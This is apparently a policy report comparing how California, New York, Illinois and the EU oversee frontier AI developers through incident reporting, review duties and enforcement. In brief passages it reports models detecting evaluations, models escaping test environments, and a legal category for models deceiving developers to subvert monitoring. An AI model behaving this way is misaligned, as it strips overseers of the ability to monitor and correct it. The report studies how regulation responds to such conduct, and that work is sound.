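# Review, escalation and enforcement in reporting-based oversight of frontier AI developers

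## What developers file, and the steps from a report to a correction

Under reporting-based oversight, the law requires companies to disclose the risks of their products to the public or to a government office, but leaves most decisions about those risks to the companies. Three US states now apply it to the developers of the most capable AI models. California enacted its law first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

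Laws of this kind specify what a developer must submit in much more detail than what the receiving office must do next. An information-only regime is one in which the law requires developers to disclose or file safety information but does not require the regulator to act on it or, in some cases, even to read it. California comes close to this. Its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review the incident reports that developers send, but the section that creates this duty does not require it to investigate, respond or act. Cal OES also receives confidential risk summaries, which it has no duty to review.

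### Who files, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A frontier developer is "large", and has additional obligations, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

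Computing power serves here as a proxy for danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a regulation, and suggests using very large training runs as a first way to identify candidates. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk separately, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control.

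Developers owe four kinds of document:

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Always in force; yearly review; material changes go online within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
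| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES staff with a need to know |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, and officials to whom the state forwards it |

In the safety framework, a developer explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous and what it does then. The framework covers capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, notes that developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, to no particular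 standard. But a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, so in effect the state can enforce rules that the company wrote for itself.

Much of a transparency report is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include all this in a system card, the technical document that leading companies already publish with a new model. They can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

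The internal-use summary fills a gap in the transparency reports, which are not required when a company uses a powerful model on its own projects without releasing it. An earlier version of the bill would have made these internal risk assessments public. The committee lists the move to a confidential channel among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

An incident report can be very short. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident" (the legal category of reportable event), a plain description, and whether the event was associated with internal use. Members of the public can file one too. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

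SB 53 supplements its filing requirements with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It is unclear whether the ban makes companies more honest or just leads them to say less. One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the statute, objected that the safest course for a company is now to avoid the subject. Someone replied that a developer cannot stay silent when the law requires it to publish a framework and risk summaries. That seems right for the required documents, but it doesn't answer the objection for interviews and blog posts.

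### How lawmakers came to prefer disclosure

Reporting was originally one part of a larger plan. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply, possibly including licenses. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have enacted part of this plan. It would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. Companies would also have needed the ability to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

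Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models turned out to be just as dangerous, and that it lacked a basis in empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. (SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also selects models by size.)

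He then asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. It set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and did not endorse any bill. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was turning SB 53 into a transparency law based on those principles. At least one developer, Anthropic, wanted something similar. Its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* called for a published framework, a system card and civil penalties, but it included no incident reports and gave companies 30 days to correct a violation.

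SB 53 was weakened before it reached the governor. According to the Assembly committee, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. The final law therefore only partly reflects what the evidence recommended. Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party risk assessment essential, and the audit requirement would have made it compulsory. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the working group's three leaders were careful to say that the law moves the state *towards* the principles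 in their report.

California may go further. In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### The case for disclosure first

Lobbying aside, a serious argument for beginning with disclosure is that it produces the evidence any later rule would need. In 2025 outsiders knew little about how developers managed risk. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on how much they reveal. The average score was 31 percent for risk mitigations and 15 percent for the effects of models once in use. Experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly or extremely fast, and the science of testing models was immature.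 A legislature in this position faces what the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI calls an "evidence dilemma". If it acts early, its rules may prove useless or unnecessary. If it waits for proof, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave it no time to respond. Disclosure eases the dilemma by providing evidence, and it requires little extra work because companies already generate most of the information for their own purposes.

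Early rules also tend to persist. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, warns that a premature response could entrench ineffective policies. It presents SB 53 as a way to let companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management while the state learns. Bommasani and colleagues draw a slightly different lesson from the internet, whose first technical choices persisted even as their risks emerged. They argue for building safety in early, while the policy window is open. The two views are compatible if early rules generate information and lawmakers can revise them, which is roughly how both groups see disclosure.

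Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favor publication over private filing, because government resources are limited and citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot a technology's harms. As a warning, they cite industries that kept what they knew to themselves. ExxonMobil's researchers, for example, projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Publication can also set off a "race to the top", because customers and rivals can see which developer has the weaker safeguards.

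Publication also helps prosecutors and whistleblowers. A company that skips its own safety procedure may break no law, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and many whistleblower protections apply only to reports of lawbreaking. Under SB 53, however, a large developer that skips a procedure in its published framework violates the law. An employee who works on safety risks can report the violation to the Attorney General with legal protection, and the Attorney General can sue.

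This is a strong case, but it supports some of the filings much better than others. Researchers and journalists can examine frameworks and transparency reports, but not internal-use summaries or incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Only the state reads those documents, so if it reads them poorly, nobody else can make up for it. Bommasani and colleagues themselves say that transparency is a means, often an insufficient one, and that a concrete plan for analyzing the information and acting on it is needed to prevent "transparency washing".

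### From a report to a correction

A report leads to a correction only if six things happen in order: the developer notices the event, the law makes it reportable, the developer files a report, the regulator reads it, the reader recognizes the danger, and someone takes effective action.

Let p₁ to p₆ be the chance that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. The chance of a correction by this route is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, which is about 0.53 if every step is at 0.9 and 0.26 if every step is at 0.8. If five steps are at 0.95 and one is at 0.1, the product is below 0.08, and perfecting the other five would raise it only to 0.1. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they show why better forms and faster deadlines achieve little if the weak step comes after filing. There are other routes. A whistleblower can bypass the developer's decision to file, and a company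 that knows it must report accidents may take more trouble to avoid them.

A developer can report only what its monitoring picks up, and problems can be hard to notice. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. When they do, tests may understate the problems the models will cause in use.

Next, the event has to fit the legal definition. The California Report recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it as reports come in, because overly broad reporting systems in other fields have collected so many unimportant reports that the important ones were hard to find. However, a narrow definition can exclude near misses. Random Lengths News mentions dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. A break-in like this may not count if it hurts nobody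 and the definition depends largely on death, injury or very large losses.

Reporting depends on the company, which may be the only party that knows about the event and may have reasons to keep quiet. Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting systems to work better where companies and regulators both want the problem fixed, or where those who report get some legal protection for doing so.

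The regulator's part begins once the filing arrives. Review means reading a filing and assessing it, and a review duty legally obliges the regulator to do so rather than just permitting it. Triage means sorting reports by urgency and seriousness to decide which get further work. Review and triage both take staff. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the federal cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits likely far exceed the cost.

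A careful reader can still miss a danger if the developer chose all the evidence in the report. Verification means checking a developer's claims against evidence that the developer did not select, such as an outside test of the model or an inspection of internal records. California has begun to build capacity for such checks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws of September 2026 that set up a register of AI auditors and a voluntary credential for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems for risk. Neither law requires a developer to obtain an audit.

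Escalation is the move from one level of response to a stronger one, such as from a written question to a formal investigation. It happens when a stated trigger occurs or an official decides to escalate. Enforcement is the use of legal power to compel a change or punish a violation. In California, Cal OES receives the incident reports, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Under the statute, Cal OES "may" pass a report on.

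## What the laws require regulators to do with the reports

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code contains almost everything that SB 53 requires of Cal OES. Under the code's general rules, "shall" is mandatory and "may" is permissive, so those two words usually show which actions the office must take and which are optional.

### California, clause by clause

The section, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, has ten subdivisions, (a) to (j). Subdivisions (a) and (b) require Cal OES to set up a channel for incident reports from developers and the public, and a confidential channel for large developers' internal-use summaries. Cal OES must also restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know their contents.

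Subdivision (c) gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also give a warning within 24 hours, but that warning doesn't have to go to Cal OES. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, but the section doesn't require one, even if the new facts make the incident look much worse.

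Subdivision (d) sets out the review duty in a single sentence. Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public. The sentence sets no deadline, does not describe what a review involves, and does not require a written conclusion.

Under subdivision (e), Cal OES or the Attorney General "may transmit" incident reports, and reports from whistleblowing employees, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They are not required to forward even an alarming report, and when they do forward one, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

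Subdivision (f) exempts both developers' filings and whistleblowing employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. Outsiders may instead learn about incidents from the annual report that subdivision (g) requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor from January 1, 2027. The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the last report, so a backlog of unreviewed filings wouldn't show up in it. Cal OES also doesn't have to describe what it did about any incident.

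Anonymity may leave little to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classified only OpenAI as large. With so few companies, almost any useful detail could identify the source.

The last three subdivisions allow Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will comply with the federal standard instead, even if that standard doesn't require any report to California. If a developer did so, Cal OES would still have to review the reports it received, but it might not receive any from that developer.

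Few of these provisions apply to internal-use summaries. Cal OES must provide a channel for submitting them and protect those it receives, and the public records law does not apply to them. But the review duty in (d) does not cover them, the express permission to forward documents in (e) does not mention them, and the annual report in (g) does not have to include them.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

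Cal OES has a duty to review a developer's report only if there is a report, and the developer owes one only if the event fits a statutory definition. The full act, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

1. A breach in which someone accesses, alters or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights (removes them from the developer's systems) without authorization, if anyone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
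2. Harm caused by "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A loss of control over a frontier model, again only if it kills or injures someone.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

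A theft of model weights by spies meets item 1 only if someone is hurt, even if the model is the most capable in the world. Likewise, a model's escape from its developer's control meets item 3 only if it injures someone. Only item 4 clearly covers an event before harm occurs, and it requires the model to have deceived its own developer, not just an outside company's computer system.

Item 2 is harder to interpret because the act doesn't make clear when a catastrophic risk "materializes." This could mean only when losses pass the act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It could also mean when the dangerous event happens, such as an autonomous cyberattack that might have done $1 billion of damage, in which case any resulting harm would count. The two readings would produce very different numbers of reports.

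SB 53 has a second, broader definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower provisions, which counts a breach of the weights if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which employees get special protection, because that protection covers those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not expand what the company must report. An engineer who guards against costly thefts of weights may therefore have whistleblower protection even if the law does not require the employer to report such a theft.

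The definition also leaves a gap before harm occurs. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company that discovers a specific and substantial danger to the public has no duty to report the danger itself to Cal OES. If the danger comes from the company's internal use of a model, Cal OES might learn of it from the internal-use summary, but no official has to read that summary. The summary also depends on the company's own assessments, since the company is only required to summarize "any assessment" of such risk.

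### The rest of California's act

The rest of the act gives the state some other duties, but none of them fills the gaps in section 22757.13.

The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This duty does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Attorney General must report each year on the employee disclosures that the office has reviewed. That requirement implies that someone reviews the disclosures but does not mandate it. The act comes closest to describing a response in a preliminary finding, where the Legislature declares that incident reporting "enables the government to monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. Findings can help a court interpret a statute, but they do not normally create duties by themselves.

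Employees can take their concerns to a whistleblower hotline run by the Attorney General. Under older law that SB 53 incorporates, the Attorney General must refer these calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. There is no such duty to refer the formal incident reports that companies submit.

Under the act, when an employee raises a concern through a large developer's internal channel, the developer must update that employee every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. Cal OES has no equivalent duty to anyone who files a report with it.

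Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under section 22757.15. A large frontier developer is liable for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or breaks its own safety framework. Employees can bring their own suits over retaliation. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large ones, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that conceals an incident.

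Cal OES also has no express power under SB 53 to demand further documents, interview staff or inspect a model. The Attorney General can issue investigative subpoenas under California's general law but does not receive the filings, which makes the lack of any duty to forward them more important. The Institute for Law & AI says that Cal OES "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior", and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company is dangerous but has broken no law.

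### New York

New York's legislature passed a more demanding version of the RAISE Act than the one that will take effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the original bill required third-party evaluations but the signed version does not. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to align the law with California's, but Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators kept a shorter reporting deadline in the negotiations. Hochul signed the amendment containing the final text on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The codified version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

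The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't delay its report for weeks by keeping its internal investigation open.

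In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Under wording that matches California's, the office "shall review" developers' incident reports and "may review" those from the public. It has no express duty to review internal-use summaries.

New York's forwarding rules differ from California's. The New York office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it "shall consider" sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue. It may also consider trade secrets and security risks, but it doesn't have to. California requires that consideration and leaves all sharing optional. New York's duty to consider referral is still weak, because an official can consider a referral briefly and decide against it, but it does require someone to consider referral for every report.

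The office also has some ways to get more information. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, with details of their owners and contact people, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. This requirement resembles a license, except that the office has no express authority to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous. One of the contact people must receive inquiries from the office, but the act doesn't expressly require the company to answer them.

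The rulemaking power is more promising. The office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, including information after an incident and direct filing of safety frameworks. It could in principle use a rule to require the follow-up reports that the statute leaves optional. Unlike SB 53, the act also makes developers share the cost of running the system, which gives the office money to pay reviewers.

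New York, unlike California, requires a developer that uses a federal reporting standard in place of the state's to send the office a copy of each incident report when it files with the federal authorities.

Under the RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The office itself can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for a missing or false disclosure statement. The act creates no right for private parties to sue, and it exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. From 2028, the office must send state leaders an annual report with anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed, along with any recommendations for changing the law. Unlike SB 53, the act contains no whistleblower protections of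 its own.

### Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives mandatory independent audits the most prominence among the features that distinguish the law from California's and New York's. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the first state law to require such audits of frontier developers.

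The laws differ most importantly in who must read incident reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of having a reasonable belief that it has occurred. Both offices "shall review" the report, but neither has to investigate or respond. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue for a penalty, therefore has a legal duty to read about the incident even if the agency never raises it.

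The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

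California and New York don't require this kind of verification, in which the auditor can look beyond the company's summary. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls. A company could therefore pass by faithfully following a lenient framework. The incident-reporting duty is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check directly whether the company reported every incident it should have. The audit may still produce some evidence on this, because the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

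The state sees less of the audit than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Either office can request access to the report, but the permitted redactions still apply. The act does not expressly require either office to read it. Others may read the published copy, which is an advantage over the internal-use summaries. Those summaries remain confidential in Illinois too, and no official has a duty to review them.

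The penalties match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A missed audit counts as a violation. Again, only the Attorney General can sue. Large developers must pay the agency's administrative costs and file disclosure statements from 2027 that include any information the agency requires. The agency's annual reports on reviewed incidents start in 2029.

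### The European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a much larger law, and only part of it concerns general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models can show compliance by following a Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the safety rules cover companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office exempts them. This threshold is a tenth of the American one.

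Article 55 of the act requires these developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines that run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Theft of model weights falls under the five-day deadline, even if nobody is injured.

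In Europe, a company that has signed the Code must also send an intermediate report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. These reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures the company has taken or recommended. A reviewer at Cal OES, by contrast, gets a short, plain statement and, if the developer chooses, an amendment.

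The Commission has powers that no American state has given its regulator. It may request documents and information (Article 91). If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, it may demand access to a model and evaluate it (Article 92). The act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Commission may request safety measures, or require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing information or access. Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

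Almost all of these powers are discretionary, and a qualified alert does not compel the Commission to use them. The articles on general-purpose models contain no equivalent to "shall review". EU institutions have a general duty to examine matters before them carefully, so leaving a report unopened would be hard to defend. But that duty is a principle of good administration and sets no procedure for incident reports.

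The same act does require regulators to respond to reports about high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. When a provider reports a serious incident, Article 73 requires the national market surveillance authority to take appropriate measures within seven days. The authority can choose which measures to take, but it must act. This duty will take effect along with the rules on high-risk systems. The AI Office has no matching deadline for the most capable general-purpose models.

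### The four regimes compared

In the table, "required" means the law expressly obliges the recipient to review a document, "permitted" means it expressly allows review, and "unmentioned" means it does neither.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers file** | Incident reports; internal-use summaries | Incident reports; internal-use summaries; disclosure statements | As in New York, plus redacted audit reports from 2028 | Serious-incident reports; under the Code, also safety frameworks and model reports |
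| **Who receives it** | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; the Attorney General also gets incident and audit reports | European AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| **Duty to read** | Developers' incident reports: required. Public's reports: permitted. Summaries: unmentioned | Same as California | Developers' incident reports: required of both recipients. Public's reports: permitted. Summaries and audits: unmentioned | Incident reports: unmentioned |
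| **Duty to respond** | None | None, but must consider forwarding to the Attorney General | None | None for general-purpose models |
| **Power to demand more** | None for Cal OES in the act | Through new rules and the contents of disclosure statements | Contents of disclosure statements; access to redacted audits | Information requests; access to models for evaluation |
| **Maximum sanction** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; market restriction, withdrawal or recall |
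| **Publication of incident information** | Anonymized annual report to state leaders from 2027 | Anonymized annual report to state leaders from 2028 | Anonymized annual report to state leaders from 2029 | No general duty to publish incident reports |

The European Commission has by far the strongest powers of these regulators, but no express duty to read incident reports. The state offices must read them, but can do little with what they learn. The term "information-only regime" therefore fits California well, New York and Illinois slightly less well, and the EU poorly, because the Commission can act forcefully if it decides to, though the legal text cannot establish whether it will.

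### What "shall review" means in court

If Cal OES stopped opening incident reports, someone could ask a California court for a writ of mandate, an order under section 1085 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure that makes a public body perform an act the law specifically requires. The person asking must generally show that the official has a clear, present duty and that they have an interest in its performance. California courts can relax the interest requirement and let an ordinary citizen sue when the case is about enforcing a public duty.

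If Cal OES had not opened the developers' incident reports, a court could fairly easily order it to start reviewing them, because subdivision (d) requires that review. The subdivision would not support an order to review the public's reports, which it only permits Cal OES to review, or the internal-use summaries, which it does not mention.

An official might skim each report for two minutes and understand little of it. How closely to read a technical report, and what to conclude from it, look like matters of discretion. California courts distinguish discretionary acts from ministerial ones, which an official must perform in a prescribed way regardless of personal judgment. A court can order an official to exercise discretion, but it does not normally dictate the result, although it can correct an abuse of discretion.

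A challenger could argue that "review" requires some genuine assessment. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the Legislature's finding about assessing and responding to risks suggests that it intended more than a cursory reading. A judge might accept that argument. But without a deadline, a standard or a written conclusion, it would be hard for a court to tell a poor review from a brief but adequate one. A duty to send the developer a written assessment within 30 days would be much easier to enforce, because a court could check whether the regulator had sent one.

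The US Supreme Court drew a similar line for federal agencies in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management was failing to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. A statute required the bureau to avoid impairing the land's suitability for preservation. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because a court can compel only a discrete action that the agency is required to take. A broad obligation to achieve an objective leaves too much to the agency's discretion, and judges who enforced it would end up supervising the agency's daily management. By this test, a court could order a regulator to carry out a required review of a particular incident report, but could not enforce a general duty to keep the public safe from frontier AI.

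In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce. Prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection that it had not approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Court reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation and has to weigh the strength of a case, the chances of success and its other priorities. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines for when to enforce.

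Both decisions interpret the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so they do not bind a California court in a case against Cal OES. They are still a useful guide to how judges treat such disputes, and California courts are similarly reluctant to tell prosecutors whom to sue. If the Attorney General read about a serious violation and did nothing, a citizen would probably have no remedy. None of the three state acts specifies circumstances in which the Attorney General must bring a case. SB 53 makes a developer "subject to" a civil penalty, which creates liability but does not require anyone to pursue it.

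A victim of an AI disaster might also sue in California over an unread report, though this is a more remote possibility. Under the state's Government Code, a public body can owe damages if it fails to perform a mandatory duty meant to prevent a particular kind of injury, and the failure causes such an injury. The claim would face the same difficulty about discretion. The victim would also have to prove that a proper review would have prevented the harm, which would be hard because the reviewer had no power to order the developer to do anything.

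The plaintiff in any of these cases would need to know that something had gone wrong. Incident reports are secret, a developer that filed one has little reason to complain if it is ignored, and the annual report omits anything Cal OES has not reviewed. The exemption in subdivision (f) covers the reports themselves, so a citizen could still request Cal OES's review procedures, or a log of how many reports arrived and when someone read them. Other exemptions might apply, and SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to keep such a log.

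## What models of self-reporting and inspection predict

A court could order Cal OES to read its incident reports, but reading is only one of the six steps between a dangerous event and a correction. A rough calculation with hypothetical figures illustrates how much such an order might achieve. Suppose developers notice 80% of dangerous events, the law makes half of those reportable, and developers report 90% of the reportable ones. Suppose also that the regulator reads half of the reports, recognizes the danger in 70% of those it reads, and brings about an effective correction in 30% of the cases it recognizes.

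The share of events that end in a correction is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 4%.

| Change | Share of events corrected |
|---|---|
| No change | About 4% |
| The law makes 90% of noticed events reportable, up from 50% | About 7% |
| The regulator reads every report, up from 50% | About 8% |
| The regulator corrects 90% of the dangers it recognizes, up from 30% | About 11% |
| All three changes together | About 41% |

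Perfect compliance with a duty to read would double the number of corrections but still leave 92% of events uncorrected. Stronger action helps most here because that step starts lowest and so has the most room to improve. Filing has the least room, and if developers filed every report they owed, the share of events corrected would rise only from 3.8% to 4.2%. Making all three changes would do far more than the sum of their separate effects because the gains multiply.

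Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps succeeded, so the figures can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. But the table assumes that improving one step does not affect the others, which is doubtful. Developers might file less if they expected the regulator to act more often. If raising the rate of action to 90% cut filing from 90% to 60%, the total would be about 8% instead of 11%. Filing would have to fall to 30% to cancel the benefit. Likewise, a wider definition of a reportable incident could produce more reports than the readers can handle.

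The calculation also treats all events alike. If the worst events are the hardest to notice, 4% is too optimistic for them.

### When it pays a developer to report

Companies choose whether to file a report, and economists have a standard model of that choice. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) describes people who can gain by causing harm. An authority examines each person with probability p and fines any offender it finds an amount s, so an offender expects to pay p × s. An offender who confesses instead pays a smaller sum, r, and avoids the examination. Offenders who care only about their average payment will confess if r is no greater than p × s.

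The authority can set r equal to p × s. The expected fine for offending is then the same as before, so the same people offend, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. Suppose 30 of 100 firms have broken a rule, and the authority examines 20% of firms and fines the offenders it finds $1 million. Without confessions, it examines 20 firms. If it reduces the fine to $200,000 for firms that confess, all 30 offenders confess, and it examines only 14 of the other 70.

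The scheme depends on those 14 examinations. If the authority stopped checking firms that report nothing, p would be zero and no firm would confess to anything that cost it money. When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to several offenses of different severity, the best policy examines people most often when they report having done nothing wrong. That policy is hard to apply in a regime built on filings, because a developer that never reports an incident would be the first to be checked, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to check it.

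The model needs some adjustment to fit the AI laws, which don't charge a fee for reporting. Here r becomes whatever a developer expects to lose by filing: staff time, awkward questions, perhaps a delayed release, or a lawsuit if the report reveals that the company broke its own safety framework. The penalty for concealment takes the place of s. The table below shows the most that an imaginary company with $20 billion in annual revenue would give up in order to report, if it considered only money and the authority always imposed the maximum fine for a single violation.

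| Maximum fine | 0.2 chance of detection | 0.8 chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, as in California | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 3% of turnover ($600 million), as in the EU | $120 million | $480 million |

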